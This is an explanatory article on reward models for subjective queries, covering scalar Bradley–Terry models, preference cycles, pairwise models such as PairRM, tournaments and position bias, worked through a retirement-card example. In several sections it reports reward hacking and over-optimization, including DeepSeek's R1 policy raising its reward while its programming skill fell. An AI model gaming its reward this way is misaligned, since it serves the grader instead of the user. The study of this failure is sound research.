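# Generative, scalar and pairwise reward models for open-ended and subjective queries

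## What a reward model does and why open-ended queries are hard to reward

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores the answers of another model, usually a large language model, so that training can push the second model toward answers with higher scores. Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first pretrain them to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Pretraining gives a model fluency and a good deal of knowledge, but it doesn't make the model answer a question the way the person asking would like. Much of the later training aims to fix this.

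*Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of this later work, describes it as having three parts: a language model that produces outputs, a reward model that evaluates them, and a learning strategy that uses the evaluations to change the language model or adjust its outputs. The learning strategy is often reinforcement learning, in which the language model being trained is called the policy.

Take the request "Write four lines for the card of a colleague who is retiring", and suppose that the policy has produced three answers. Answer A is warm and plain. Answer B is funny. Answer C is polished but generic, a verse that would suit anyone leaving any office. (Every number attached to these cards is an invention, there only to show the arithmetic.)

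Few people could say how many points out of ten A deserves, and two people who tried would probably use the scale differently. Choosing between two cards is easier, so developers collect preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to one query and a label for the preferred one. The labels can come from hired raters or from another language model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used an earlier model of its own to label pairs for its reasoning model R1. The earlier model judged each pair four times, with the two answers in random order to offset any bias toward a position. The team averaged the four judgments, kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than one point, and kept the lengths of chosen and rejected answers comparable across the dataset. This produced 66,000 pairs.

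The reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model, with a new last layer that outputs a single number. Training on the pairs adjusts the model until the preferred answer tends to get the higher number, usually with a loss function from the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. It can then score answers that no rater has seen, which matters because a policy generates far more answers during training than people could read.

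The simplest way to use the scores is best-of-N, which involves no further training. The policy generates N answers, and the system keeps the one that the reward model rates highest. If A scores 8, B scores 6 and C scores 4, the user gets A. Because the policy doesn't change, it has to generate N answers again for the next request.

### From scores to a training signal

Reinforcement learning changes the policy. DeepSeek's researchers introduced one widely used method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), and *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) calls it the "workhorse" of training on problems with checkable answers. For each query the policy writes a group of G answers, 64 in the DeepSeekMath experiments and 16 for R1. Each answer i receives a reward r_i, and the method turns the rewards into advantages:

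$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. The update makes answers above the group average more likely and answers below it less likely (*COPO*, 2025). To keep the policy from moving too far, GRPO clips the effect of large changes in an answer's probability and penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model. The older method, PPO, needed a second network about the size of the policy to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves memory.

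With rewards of 8, 6 and 4 for the three cards, the mean is 6 and the standard deviation is about 1.63, so the advantages are +1.22 for A, 0 for B and −1.22 for C. B may be a good card, but training neither reinforces nor discourages it because its reward equals the group mean.

If the rewards were 6.2, 6.1 and 6.0 instead, the advantages would be exactly the same, because adding a constant to every reward or multiplying them all by a positive number doesn't change the advantages. This is convenient, since nobody has to decide what an 8 means. But a difference of a tenth of a point, which could easily be noise in the reward model, then changes the policy as much as a difference of two points. This problem hardly arises when a sum is marked 1 or 0, but one would expect it when a reward model scores greetings cards.

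Ties cause a different problem. If every answer in the group gets the same reward, the advantage is zero and the group contributes no training signal. *RePO* (2025) finds this especially in tasks that are too easy or too hard for the policy. A reward model that gives every decent card a 7 would have the same effect.

### Queries with a check and queries without one

Some queries don't need a learned reward model. A short program can compare the answer to "What is 17 times 24?" with 408. If a request for code comes with tests, the reward can depend on whether the code passes them. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the policy has to put its final answer to a maths problem in a fixed format, such as inside a box, so that a program can find and check it. For competition code, a compiler runs the policy's answer against prepared test cases. An early version, R1-Zero, was trained on rule-based rewards alone, and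 its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek kept learned reward models out of this part of the training because the team had seen policies exploit them in long runs.

A program can check that a retirement card has four lines and mentions retirement, but all three cards pass that check. Comparison with a reference answer doesn't help either, since two excellent cards may have hardly a word in common. Rules that add points for warm words or deduct them for stock phrases are guesses about what makes a card good, and the policy could satisfy them without writing a better card. They would also be of no use for the next query, which might be a request for advice about a quarrel with a landlord. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) similarly states that the criteria in general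 domains are more varied and complex, and that there is often no reference or ground truth to compare with.

An open-ended query is one where neither a reference answer nor a mechanical check settles which response is right. The boundary is not sharp, since tests for a program cover only the cases somebody thought of, and a poem with a fixed metre is partly checkable. Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, argues that verifiability is a matter of degree, that the standard training techniques still work on hard-to-verify tasks but take longer, and that AI is improving quickly at many of them. Todd lists creative writing among the few that may be improving more slowly than average, though probably still fast. Calling open-ended queries hard to reward therefore describes the quality of the reward signal and doesn't imply that models have stopped getting better at them.

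A poor reward signal can lead to reward hacking, in which the policy raises the reward without raising the quality that the reward should measure. Suppose the raters behind the preference pairs favored polished writing. The reward model would learn to score C highly, and the policy would learn to write C for every colleague as its reward rose. DeepSeek saw reward hacking with R1's helpfulness reward model. As training went on, the reward rose while the policy's performance on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, fell. The team therefore used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of reinforcement learning.

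That final stage also brought R1's largest gains on open-ended chat. Its score rose from 62.1 to 87.6 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 75.6 to 92.3 on Arena-Hard. This is decent evidence that limited use of a reward model can help, but it has two weaknesses. The stage mixed preference rewards with rule-based ones, so the gains can't all be attributed to the reward model, and both benchmarks used another language model, GPT-4 Turbo, to compare answers in pairs. The damage on Codeforces was noticed because programming performance can be measured independently. No comparable measure would have exposed a slow decline in the quality of retirement cards. DeepSeek concluded that dependable reward models are difficult to build for tasks such as writing. Where it had no reliable signal, it relied on human-annotated supervised examples and limited reinforcement learning to hundreds of steps.

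### Three senses of "subjective"

People call the card request subjective, and the word covers at least three situations that ask different things of a reward model.

People with relevant practice widely agree on some judgments of taste. Most experienced editors would probably notice that C could go to anyone and mark it down for that. No program can check for this quality, but a reward model that ranks C first has still made a mistake in a fairly ordinary sense, and more careful raters would help correct it.

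Sometimes the user states their own preference in the query. If the request also says "she can't stand sentimental cards", B ranks above A, although neither card has changed. Raters with quite different senses of humour could agree on that ranking because the request specifies what to avoid. A reward model gets such cases right only if its score depends closely on the text of the query. A model that had learned from its training pairs to score warm cards higher, whatever the request, would rank these two wrongly.

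People differ on some questions. Without the extra sentence, one office would choose A and another would choose B, and neither would have misread anything. Hiring more raters gives a better estimate of the split, but it does not establish that either card is correct. A preference pair still needs a label, and a majority vote records "A" whether the split is 55 to 45 or 95 to 5.

A single query can involve all of these. A request for a funny card settles the tone, but raters may agree that one joke is stale and disagree about whether another goes too far.

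### Kinds of reward model

Liu and colleagues sort reward models by what they output and how they score. The first criterion gives three types. A scalar reward model produces a number through a trained output layer and writes no text. A generative reward model writes its judgment, and a program then extracts a score or a choice from the text. A hybrid reward model, which Liu and colleagues call "semi-scalar", writes a critique and then gives a number, either from an output layer or from the probability it assigns to a particular token.

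Scoring can be pointwise, where each answer gets its own score, or pairwise, where the model picks the better of two answers. Either pattern can be used with any of the three kinds of output, which gives six combinations.

| Output | Pointwise scoring | Pairwise scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar | Bradley–Terry reward model: one number for each answer | PairRM: one number for the pair, whose sign shows the winner |
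| Hybrid | Critique-out-Loud (CLoud): a critique of the answer, then a number | A judge's verdict on two answers, with the probability of the verdict token as the number |
| Generative | Liu and colleagues' own model, DeepSeek-GRM: a written assessment that contains a score for each answer | LLM-as-a-Judge: a language model that names the better answer in text |

A reward model trained on pairs doesn't have to score in pairs. A Bradley–Terry reward model learns from preference pairs, but once trained it scores pointwise, so it can rate card A on its own. PairRM needs a second card to compare. The difference matters for GRPO, whose formula requires a number for every answer in the group. Pointwise scoring doesn't require training on preference pairs either. DeepSeek trained R1's safety reward model on individual answers to 106,000 prompts, with each answer labeled "safe" or "unsafe".

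Other papers use fewer categories. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) and *RRC* (2026) all divide reward models into discriminative (roughly, scalar) and generative. The hybrid row has no fixed place in that scheme. For example, one method asks a language model whether an answer is a good response to the query and uses the probability of the token "Yes" as the reward. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) calls this an explicit generative reward model, and the 2026 survey also counts token probabilities as generative. Liu and colleagues put such probabilities in the hybrid row because the final output is a scalar. That placement seems more useful, because a probability can capture small differences that a written verdict alone leaves out.

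### Measuring a reward model's accuracy

Testing a reward model with a full reinforcement learning run takes a lot of compute, so researchers mostly test it on labelled answers. Pairwise accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which the reward model ranks the answer labelled as better above the other, and guessing gives 50%. Best-of-N accuracy is the share of queries on which the model picks the answer labelled as best out of N, and guessing gives one in N. Some benchmarks, such as RMB, include test sets for both measures.

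The two measures can give different results. Suppose the labels rank the cards A, B, C from best to worst. One reward model scores A 8, C 6 and B 4, and another scores B 8, A 6 and C 4. Both get two of the three pairs right, a pairwise accuracy of 67%, but only the first picks the best card. Only the top pick matters in best-of-N, because the other cards are discarded.

Agreement between human raters gives some idea of what counts as good accuracy for a reward model. According to Naru News' *What is a reward model in AI?*, two hired raters in OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT study chose the same answer only about 73% of the time, and the reward model matched people's choices about 7 times in 10. The model's accuracy is well short of 100% but looks respectable given how often the raters disagreed. Because the 73% figure doesn't separate careless rating from honest differences of taste, it doesn't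 show how much of the remaining disagreement better labels would remove.

Both measures also ignore the distances between scores, which GRPO uses. Suppose the reward model that scored A 8, C 6 and B 4 instead scored them 8, 7.9 and 1. The order would be the same, and so would its accuracy on either measure. But the advantage of C, the generic card, would rise from 0 to about +0.69, close to A's +0.72, so training would push the policy toward C nearly as hard as toward A.

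## The Bradley–Terry model: one number for each answer

The distances between a scalar reward model's scores have a definite meaning during training, although benchmarks don't use them. This meaning usually comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of contests that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and that Ernst Zermelo had studied in the 1920s. The model gives each competitor a hidden strength, and the gap between two strengths determines the probability that one beats the other, as in chess ratings. In a reward model, the competitors are two answers to the same query, and a rater's choice decides the winner.

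### From two scores to a probability

A language model turns its input text into a long list of numbers and uses the list to predict the next token. The new last layer of a scalar reward model is linear. It multiplies each number in the list by a learned weight and adds the results to get one score, r(x, y), for the query x and the answer y.

For two retirement cards written for the same query, the probability that a rater prefers A to B is

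$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Dividing the top and bottom of the first fraction by e^{r(A)} gives the second, which depends only on the difference between the scores. The second fraction is the logistic function of that difference, written σ(r(A) − r(B)). If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and the probability is 1/(1 + 0.45), or about 0.69. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same probability, but doubling the original scores to 2.4 and 0.8 would raise it to 0.83. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, so it discards the information about confidence contained in the scale of the scores.

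Training lowers the average of the following loss over all the preference pairs:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(\text{preferred}) - r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

With the scores above, the loss is 0.37 if the rater chose A and 1.17 if the rater chose B. The gradient of the loss with respect to the score gap is equal in size to the probability the model gave to the answer the rater rejected, which is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 0.69 if the rater chose B. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly and confidently therefore hardly change the model.

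Solving the formula for the gap gives the log-odds of the preference:

$$r(A) - r(B) = \log \frac{P(A \succ B)}{1 - P(A \succ B)}$$

If 55% of raters choose A and each choice is a separate label in the data, the loss is lowest at a score gap of 0.20. For a 95% majority, the best gap is 2.94. So if developers keep the individual labels instead of replacing them with a majority vote, a scalar model can record how divided the raters were, but not who was in the minority.

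### What "limited expressive power" can mean

The usual complaint about this design is that it has limited expressive power, and the phrase can stand for four separate claims:

- A single score forces all the answers to a query into one order.
- The score merges several criteria and gives no reasons.
- A preference label doesn't say which criterion decided the choice.
- The output is the same on every run, so repeated sampling adds nothing.

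Only the claim about order concerns which preferences a score can represent. The others concern explanation, training data and computation. A scalar model could have all three of those weaknesses and still rank every pair of cards correctly.

### Three raters and a cycle

Suppose three colleagues rank the cards for the original request. One ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the last C, A, B. Each colleague is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority preferences form a cycle, which social choice theorists call a Condorcet cycle.

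No three numbers can reproduce these majorities. If A scores above B and B above C, then A must score above C, and the group prefers C to A. The log-odds show the size of the mismatch. A two-thirds majority has odds of 2 to 1, so each step around the cycle contributes log 2, or about 0.693, and the three steps sum to about 2.08. In the Bradley–Terry model each step is a difference between two scores, and the differences cancel:

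$$(r(A) - r(B)) + (r(B) - r(C)) + (r(C) - r(A)) = 0$$

Training still produces a score for each card. If the data contain each pair equally often, setting the derivative of the loss to zero shows that, at the best fit, each card's predicted wins must equal its wins in the data. A wins 2/3 of its comparisons with B and 1/3 of those with C, which add up to 1, and the totals for B and C are also 1. Equal scores predict 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 for every card, so they meet this condition, and no unequal scores minimize the loss. The best scalar model therefore gives all three cards the same score and predicts 0.5 for every pair. Its average loss is 0.693, compared with 0.637 for a model that predicts the true two-thirds each time.

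Equal scores are arguably fair, since no card has a better claim than the others, but they don't show that the group prefers A to B. In GRPO, a group made up of these three cards would have equal rewards and so contribute no training signal. Some pairwise models can represent the cycle.

### When a reward can represent the majority's choices

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, considered rewards that give a higher number to whichever of any two answers the majority prefers, without requiring a particular formula linking scores to probabilities. They proved that, if no pair is exactly tied, such a reward exists if and only if the majority preferences contain no Condorcet cycle.

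The argument above about A, B and C proves one half of the theorem. For the other half, suppose there is no cycle. If we start from any answer and keep moving to one that beats it, we can't return to an earlier answer, so we must end at one that nothing beats. We give that answer the highest score, remove it, and repeat with the rest. The same paper shows that any longer cycle contains a cycle of three answers, so checking every set of three is enough to rule out cycles.

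The theorem also implies that a total order preserves which answer wins each comparison when preferences are transitive, meaning that A beats C whenever A beats B and B beats C. The practical importance of the complaint therefore depends on how often preferences are cyclic.

Three answers can be ranked in six ways. When Liu, Long and colleagues randomly drew the share of raters holding each ranking, about 6% of the draws produced a cycle. They also proved that, with at least three raters, the probability of at least one cycle among n answers approaches one exponentially fast as n grows. They conclude that reward models can't fully capture human preferences.

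The proof is sound, but the conclusion depends a good deal on how the raters are modeled. In one version, every ranking is equally likely, so the raters have no shared taste. In the other, the Luce model, each rater builds a ranking by drawing answers one at a time, with probabilities proportional to fixed weights. Under that model, the chance that a random rater puts one answer above another has exactly the Bradley–Terry form. A large enough panel would recover the order of the weights, and cycles appear because the number of answers grows while the panel stays the same size. A cycle somewhere in a long list may also be harmless. In the paper's example with four answers, three form a cycle and the fourth beats them all, so a reward model that put the fourth on top would work well for best-of-N.

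### The cycle test

Matching the preference probabilities is a stricter requirement than getting the order right. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) states that, when the comparisons link all the answers together, Bradley–Terry scores can match every preference probability exactly if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle of comparisons. The three colleagues' log-odds sum to 2.08, so they don't meet this condition. Preferences can also fail to meet it when the majorities are transitive.

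Xing's example also applies to the cards. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 88% prefer B to C. The majority preferences give a consistent order of A, B, C. The log-odds are 0.4, 0.4 and 2.0, so the sum around the cycle from A to B to C and back to A is 0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2.0. Because this sum is not zero, no exact fit exists. The best fit again matches total wins, which are 0.60 + 0.60 = 1.20 for A and 0.40 + 0.88 = 1.28 for B. With C's score set to 0, A gets about 0.98 and B about 1.11. The model ranks B first, although a majority prefers A to either of the other cards.

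Probabilities like these could arise if raters notice some differences more easily than others. They might see that C is generic when it's beside a funny card but miss it beside a warm, plain one. Xing distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the answers are close in value from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. Both produce splits near 50–50, and the Bradley–Terry model treats both as small gaps in quality. More labels of the same kind don't help, because choice probabilities alone aren't enough to separate the raters' values from their attention and default habits.

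Xing looked for the problem in votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two language models. Dropping ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds (measured by weighted squares). Sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average and would rarely produce as much as 4.2% (p = 0.008). But the best set of scores lost only 0.0034 bits of information per comparison, against about 0.08 bits for the three colleagues.

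Cycles exist in real votes, but in this dataset they hurt the Bradley–Terry model very little. However, the items were whole models, and the votes pooled many queries and many people. Pooling can create cycles, and it could also average out cycles on particular queries, so the result doesn't show how common cycles are among the answers to a single query, such as a request for a poem. Most preference datasets can't show this either. A query with only two answers can't reveal a cycle, and a benchmark of isolated pairs can't penalize a model for imposing a total order.

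### Merged criteria and missing reasons

A rater who compares two cards may care about warmth, humour, length and other qualities. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the ideal scalar reward as a weighted sum of such criteria, with weights that suit the query. Suppose card A scores 9 for warmth and 3 for humour, and card B scores 4 and 8. If warmth has a weight of 0.6 and humour 0.4, A gets 6.6 and B gets 5.6. The 6.6 alone doesn't show whether the card was warm or moderately good in some other way.

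A scalar model can still use different criteria for different queries, even though it merges them into one number. The score depends on the query as well as the answer, so the network can change the weights internally. If the request adds that the colleague can't stand sentimental cards, weights of 0.1 and 0.9 would give A 3.6 and B 7.6, which correctly puts B first. Developers would have to test whether a particular model has learned to do this. But a scalar model can't show its weights to a developer who suspects that it is rewarding polish. Such an explanation would help someone find out why a policy has gone wrong, although GRPO wouldn't use it because its formula takes only the number.

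### A label without a reason

Preference labels don't record why a rater preferred an answer. If a rater prefers A to C, the model has to infer from patterns across many pairs whether the reason was A's warmth, plain wording or shorter length. Wang and colleagues point out that if most of the preferred answers in a dataset are detailed or polite, the model may give more weight to detail or politeness on all queries, including those where neither matters.

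Generative reward models trained on the same labels have the same problem. In a pairwise task, a model can pick the right answer for a bad reason, and rewarding the correct label reinforces the bad reason along with the choice. Wang and colleagues compared critiques by several generative judges with critiques by human annotators. When the judges chose the answer that humans preferred, their critiques were flawed 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1, a model trained specifically to judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro assessed all the critiques, including its own, and counted a critique as flawed if it didn't match the human one closely enough. Some of the critiques it marked down may have been reasonable. Even with a generous allowance for that, a model that writes out its reasons can still learn bad ones when it is trained on correct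 labels.

The direct remedy is to collect more information from raters, which scalar models can also use. A multi-objective reward model learns to predict a separate score for each attribute, such as helpfulness, correctness or verbosity, from training data that contain those scores. ArmoRM, an example from 2024, combines the predicted scores through a gating layer, a small component that sets the weight of each attribute. According to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), only this gating layer learns from the Bradley–Terry loss.

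Attribute scores are expensive to collect, and models trained on them alone are often weak. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) puts two output layers on one shared network. One layer learns an overall score from preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss, and the other learns attribute scores by minimizing squared error. A single pass produces both. In one test on RewardBench, a standard benchmark of preference pairs, a 7-billion-parameter model trained only on attributes scored 66.0. Joint training raised the attribute layer's result to 79.9. The overall-score layer also improved, from 64.2 to 71.0 in a smaller model.

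The combination also made the reward harder to exploit. Zhang and colleagues trained policies on familiar kinds of prompts and measured quality with a separate, larger reward model. Quality rose slowly and then fell when they trained against an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, but it kept rising with the jointly trained model. The benefit appeared even when they used only the overall score and ignored the attribute layer, which suggests that the attribute labels had improved the shared network. Results on unfamiliar prompts were more mixed, since with a stronger base network, training against the ordinary model led to no clear reward hacking either.

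These results address the complaint about uninformative labels fairly well, and developers can inspect the attribute scores. They don't solve the problem of cyclic preferences. If the training method averages the attributes into one reward, or weights them in a way that depends only on the query, the answers to that query again fall into a single order, which can't represent a cycle.

### The same output on every run

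A scalar model processes the query and answer in a single pass without generating text, so it takes considerably less computation to run than a generative model (*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, 2026). It gives the same score each time for the same input, so averaging eight runs doesn't change the result, whereas a generative model can sample eight different judgments and combine them by voting. *RRC* left scalar models out of one of its comparisons of training compute because they have no equivalent way to use extra computation.

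This claim is correct, but two points weaken it. First, a Bradley–Terry model already outputs a probability. If a judge would choose A in 69% of its samples, estimating that 0.69 takes many samples, while a scalar model can give it in one pass, assuming its estimate is accurate. Second, developers can train several scalar models and combine their scores. In the RewardBench tests by Zhang and colleagues, an ensemble of three raised the average score from 68.2 to 71.0 with a large training set and from 64.2 to 65.2 with a small one, but this requires training and running three models.

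Voting doesn't always add much. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) lists results for J1, a family of generative judges, with one judgment and with a majority vote over 32. On a benchmark of human preferences, voting raised the 70-billion-parameter J1's score from 66.3 to 67.0. The largest gain listed for J1 was 2.7 points, for the 8-billion-parameter version on a benchmark of correctness.

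Skywork-Reward-V2 is the best evidence that ordinary scalar models had room to improve. Its eight models have 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and were trained only with the Bradley–Terry loss. On seven benchmarks, the 8-billion-parameter model outscored the open reward models that Liu, Zeng and colleagues compared it with. They focused their work on the training data. Human annotators checked a small set of pairs under a strict protocol, using search engines and other tools. Language models then labeled more pairs, using similar human-checked examples as a guide, and the researchers looked for pairs like those that the current reward model got wrong. After eight rounds, they used automatic filtering to extend the method to a final set of 26 million pairs.

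By contrast, changing the loss function hadn't raised average performance among older models built on one 27-billion-parameter base. Wang and colleagues say that Bradley–Terry models suit only surface qualities, such as style and politeness. Skywork-Reward-V2's good scores on tests of correctness are hard to reconcile with that claim. For many queries, the labels seem to have limited performance more than the use of a single number for each answer did.

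### Over-optimization

A reward model that does well on a benchmark can still fail when a policy trains against it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the classic study of this failure. Because human labels were too expensive, the study replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. The gold model labeled pairs of answers, and smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from those labels. The researchers then optimized policies against the proxies and tracked how the gold model scored the policies' answers.

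They measured how far a policy had moved from its starting point with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions. Writing d for its square root, they found that the gold reward follows

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

α describes the initial gain and β the damage from exploiting the proxy's errors. For best-of-N, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, while the proxy's score continues to rise. The researchers had chosen the best-of-N formula from data with N up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000. Larger proxies and more data raised the peak. A larger policy gained less from the optimization but didn't over-optimize more.

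These experiments don't show that scalar reward models lack expressive power. The gold model was a scalar model and always labeled the answer it scored higher as preferred, so a total order fitted its labels perfectly. The proxies failed because they learned that order imperfectly, and optimization favored the answers they overrated.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern in methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate scalar reward model. The study used GPT-4's judgments to measure quality and found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods.

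Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the achievable gain depends on the amount of preference data. It grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$$

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the policy may use. Once K exceeds log M, further optimization has nothing reliable to work with. They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, scalar proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The square root of log M fitted the peak reward far better than M or its square root did, although log M without the root fitted almost as well in several settings. If the law holds, data are a slow remedy. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the square root of log M by only 1.4.

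Their upper bound applies to any method that learns from the comparisons, whatever form its output takes. But it assumes that the quality of one answer gives no information about the quality of another. A pretrained model, scalar or generative, can do better than the bound by recognizing similarities between answers.

Generative judges are vulnerable in practice too. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained judges to compare pairs of stories, then used them to train policies for creative writing. A larger judge, trained on Reddit votes on stories, rated the results. One policy was trained against a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before giving its verdict. Its rating rose to 803, then fell to 501 by the last comparable step. A policy trained against an off-the-shelf version of the same judge was rated 542 at that step.

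Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on fixed pairs of stories than judges that answered immediately, but policies trained with the immediate judges reached the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning may not explain these results. The ratings also depend on the larger judge, which agreed with Reddit votes on 79% of human-written story pairs but was not checked against such votes on the policies' stories.

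## PairRM and other pairwise models: choosing between two answers

A scalar reward model scores each card separately. A pairwise reward model compares two cards at a time, as the human raters did, so it can detect that C is generic when a more personal card is beside it. Its preferences also don't have to fit a single ranking of all the cards. However, it can't score a card by itself, and best-of-N and GRPO usually involve many more than two answers.

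### How PairRM compares two answers

*LLM-Blender* (Jiang, Ren and Lin, 2023) introduced PairRanker, a pairwise model for choosing among the answers of several language models. Later papers usually call this design PairRM. Its input is one text sequence containing the query and two answers, each preceded by a marker. A network of 400 million parameters processes the whole sequence, and every token can use information from every other token. What the network computes for one answer therefore depends on the other answer as well as on the query.

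The network produces a list of numbers for each marker. A smaller network combines the query's list with A's to give A a score, then does the same for B. The output is the difference:

$$s(A, B) = u(A \mid B) - u(B \mid A)$$

Here u(A | B) is A's score when it is compared with B, and the sign of s shows which answer wins. s resembles the score gap in the Bradley–Terry model, but A's score can change when C replaces B. The gaps around a cycle of comparisons therefore don't have to sum to zero, so PairRM can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

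Jiang and colleagues built the training data from 11 language models' answers to 100,000 queries. They labeled each pair of answers using BARTScore, an automatic measure of similarity, rather than human votes, and the answer closer to a reference answer counted as better. This label is dubious for an open-ended query such as the retirement card.

On 5,000 test queries, ChatGPT compared the answers and ranked them by number of wins. PairRanker's picks had an average rank of 3.20 (lower is better), ahead of 3.50 for the best method that scored answers separately and 3.90 for the best single language model. But ChatGPT saw the reference answers while judging, and the study had no large-scale human evaluation. The results are therefore decent evidence that comparing two answers directly helps predict which is closer to a reference, but weaker evidence that it helps with questions of taste.

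### From two answers to many

N answers form N(N − 1)/2 pairs. Comparing every pair takes 28 comparisons for eight answers, 120 for a GRPO group of 16, as in R1's training, 2,016 for a group of 64, and 4,950 for 100 answers. Running each pair in both orders doubles these numbers, while a scalar model needs only one pass per answer.

By default, PairRanker compares every pair of answers in both orders and scores each answer by adding up its margins over the others. This sum can discard information from the pairwise comparisons. In the three-card cycle, each card wins one comparison and loses another by the same margin, so all three totals are equal, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

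A method that needs less compute keeps the best answer so far and compares it with each remaining answer in turn, which takes N − 1 comparisons. Jiang and colleagues tested it on news summaries, with 15 candidate summaries from each of two search methods. A score for word overlap with a reference summary rose from 44.56 to 47.29. Comparing all pairs raised it slightly further, to 47.39.

A knockout tournament also takes N − 1 comparisons, and the matches within a round can run at the same time. *Aligning Large Language Models by On-Policy Self-Judgment* (2024) used one for best-of-N, with a policy that judged its own answers. *PairJudge RM* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) trained a generative model to run tournaments for maths problems. The model takes two solutions with different final answers, writes out its checks and labels each correct or incorrect. A solution labelled correct eliminates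 one labelled incorrect. If both are labelled correct, one advances at random, and if both are labelled incorrect, both are eliminated.

With 16 to 64 solutions per problem, the tournament reached an average accuracy of 73.0% on MATH-500, a standard set of maths problems. The best competing reward model reached 66.3%, and taking the most common answer reached 69.4%. On the harder Olympiad Bench, the tournament beat the most common answer by only about one point. One competing model also took solutions in pairs but output scores without written reasoning. It came last on MATH-500 with 62.4%, so putting two solutions side by side evidently wasn't enough by itself.

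The method has limits for cards, because it makes no sense to call two cards both wrong, and a knockout finds a winner without ranking the rest. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) therefore uses knockouts only to find the best answer. To rate every answer, it compares all the pairs, or a sample of them, and converts the results to Elo ratings, as in chess.

A cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, causes further trouble. In a knockout with these three cards, one gets a bye and meets the winner of the other two. The draw decides the winner, because the only card that could beat the one with the bye loses the first match. According to the survey *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018), the guarantee for a well-known knockout algorithm assumes a strong form of transitivity, which rules out such cycles.

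*Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026) found that it mattered little in practice which answers were drawn against each other. In its tournaments, several language-model judges vote on each match, each considering one aspect, such as logical soundness. Across five random draws, accuracy on problems from the AIME competition stayed between 80.7% and 84.0% for solutions by GPT-5.2. The judges' preferences were transitive in 89% to 98% of sets of three answers, whereas coin flips without ties would give 75%. Most of the tasks had right answers, though, which probably makes preferences more consistent than they would be for poems.

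Developers can also compare every answer with one fixed reference answer. This takes N comparisons and gives each answer a score, its probability of beating the reference. But the scores again put all the answers in one order, which can depend on the choice of reference. Suppose each card in the cycle beats the next with probability 2/3. With A as the reference, C scores 2/3, A scores 1/2 against itself and B scores 1/3, so C comes first. A comes first if B is the reference, and B comes first if C is the reference. *Arena-lite* (2025), which ranks whole language models, reports that direct tournaments were more reliable than comparisons with a baseline and needed fewer matches.

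### Position bias and ties

Swapping the order of two answers can change which one a pairwise model picks. PairRanker's training shuffled the order of each pair, and after training it picked the same news summary in both orders more than 90% of the time.

Language models prompted to judge can be much less consistent. Guan and Du used GPT-5-mini to judge solutions by two other models. When GPT-5.2 had written the solutions, GPT-5-mini chose the first one shown only 32% to 36% of the time. On one maths competition with solutions by the much weaker Qwen3-8B, it chose the first one 68% of the time. No fixed correction could handle both cases, because the same model favoured the second position in one and the first in the other.

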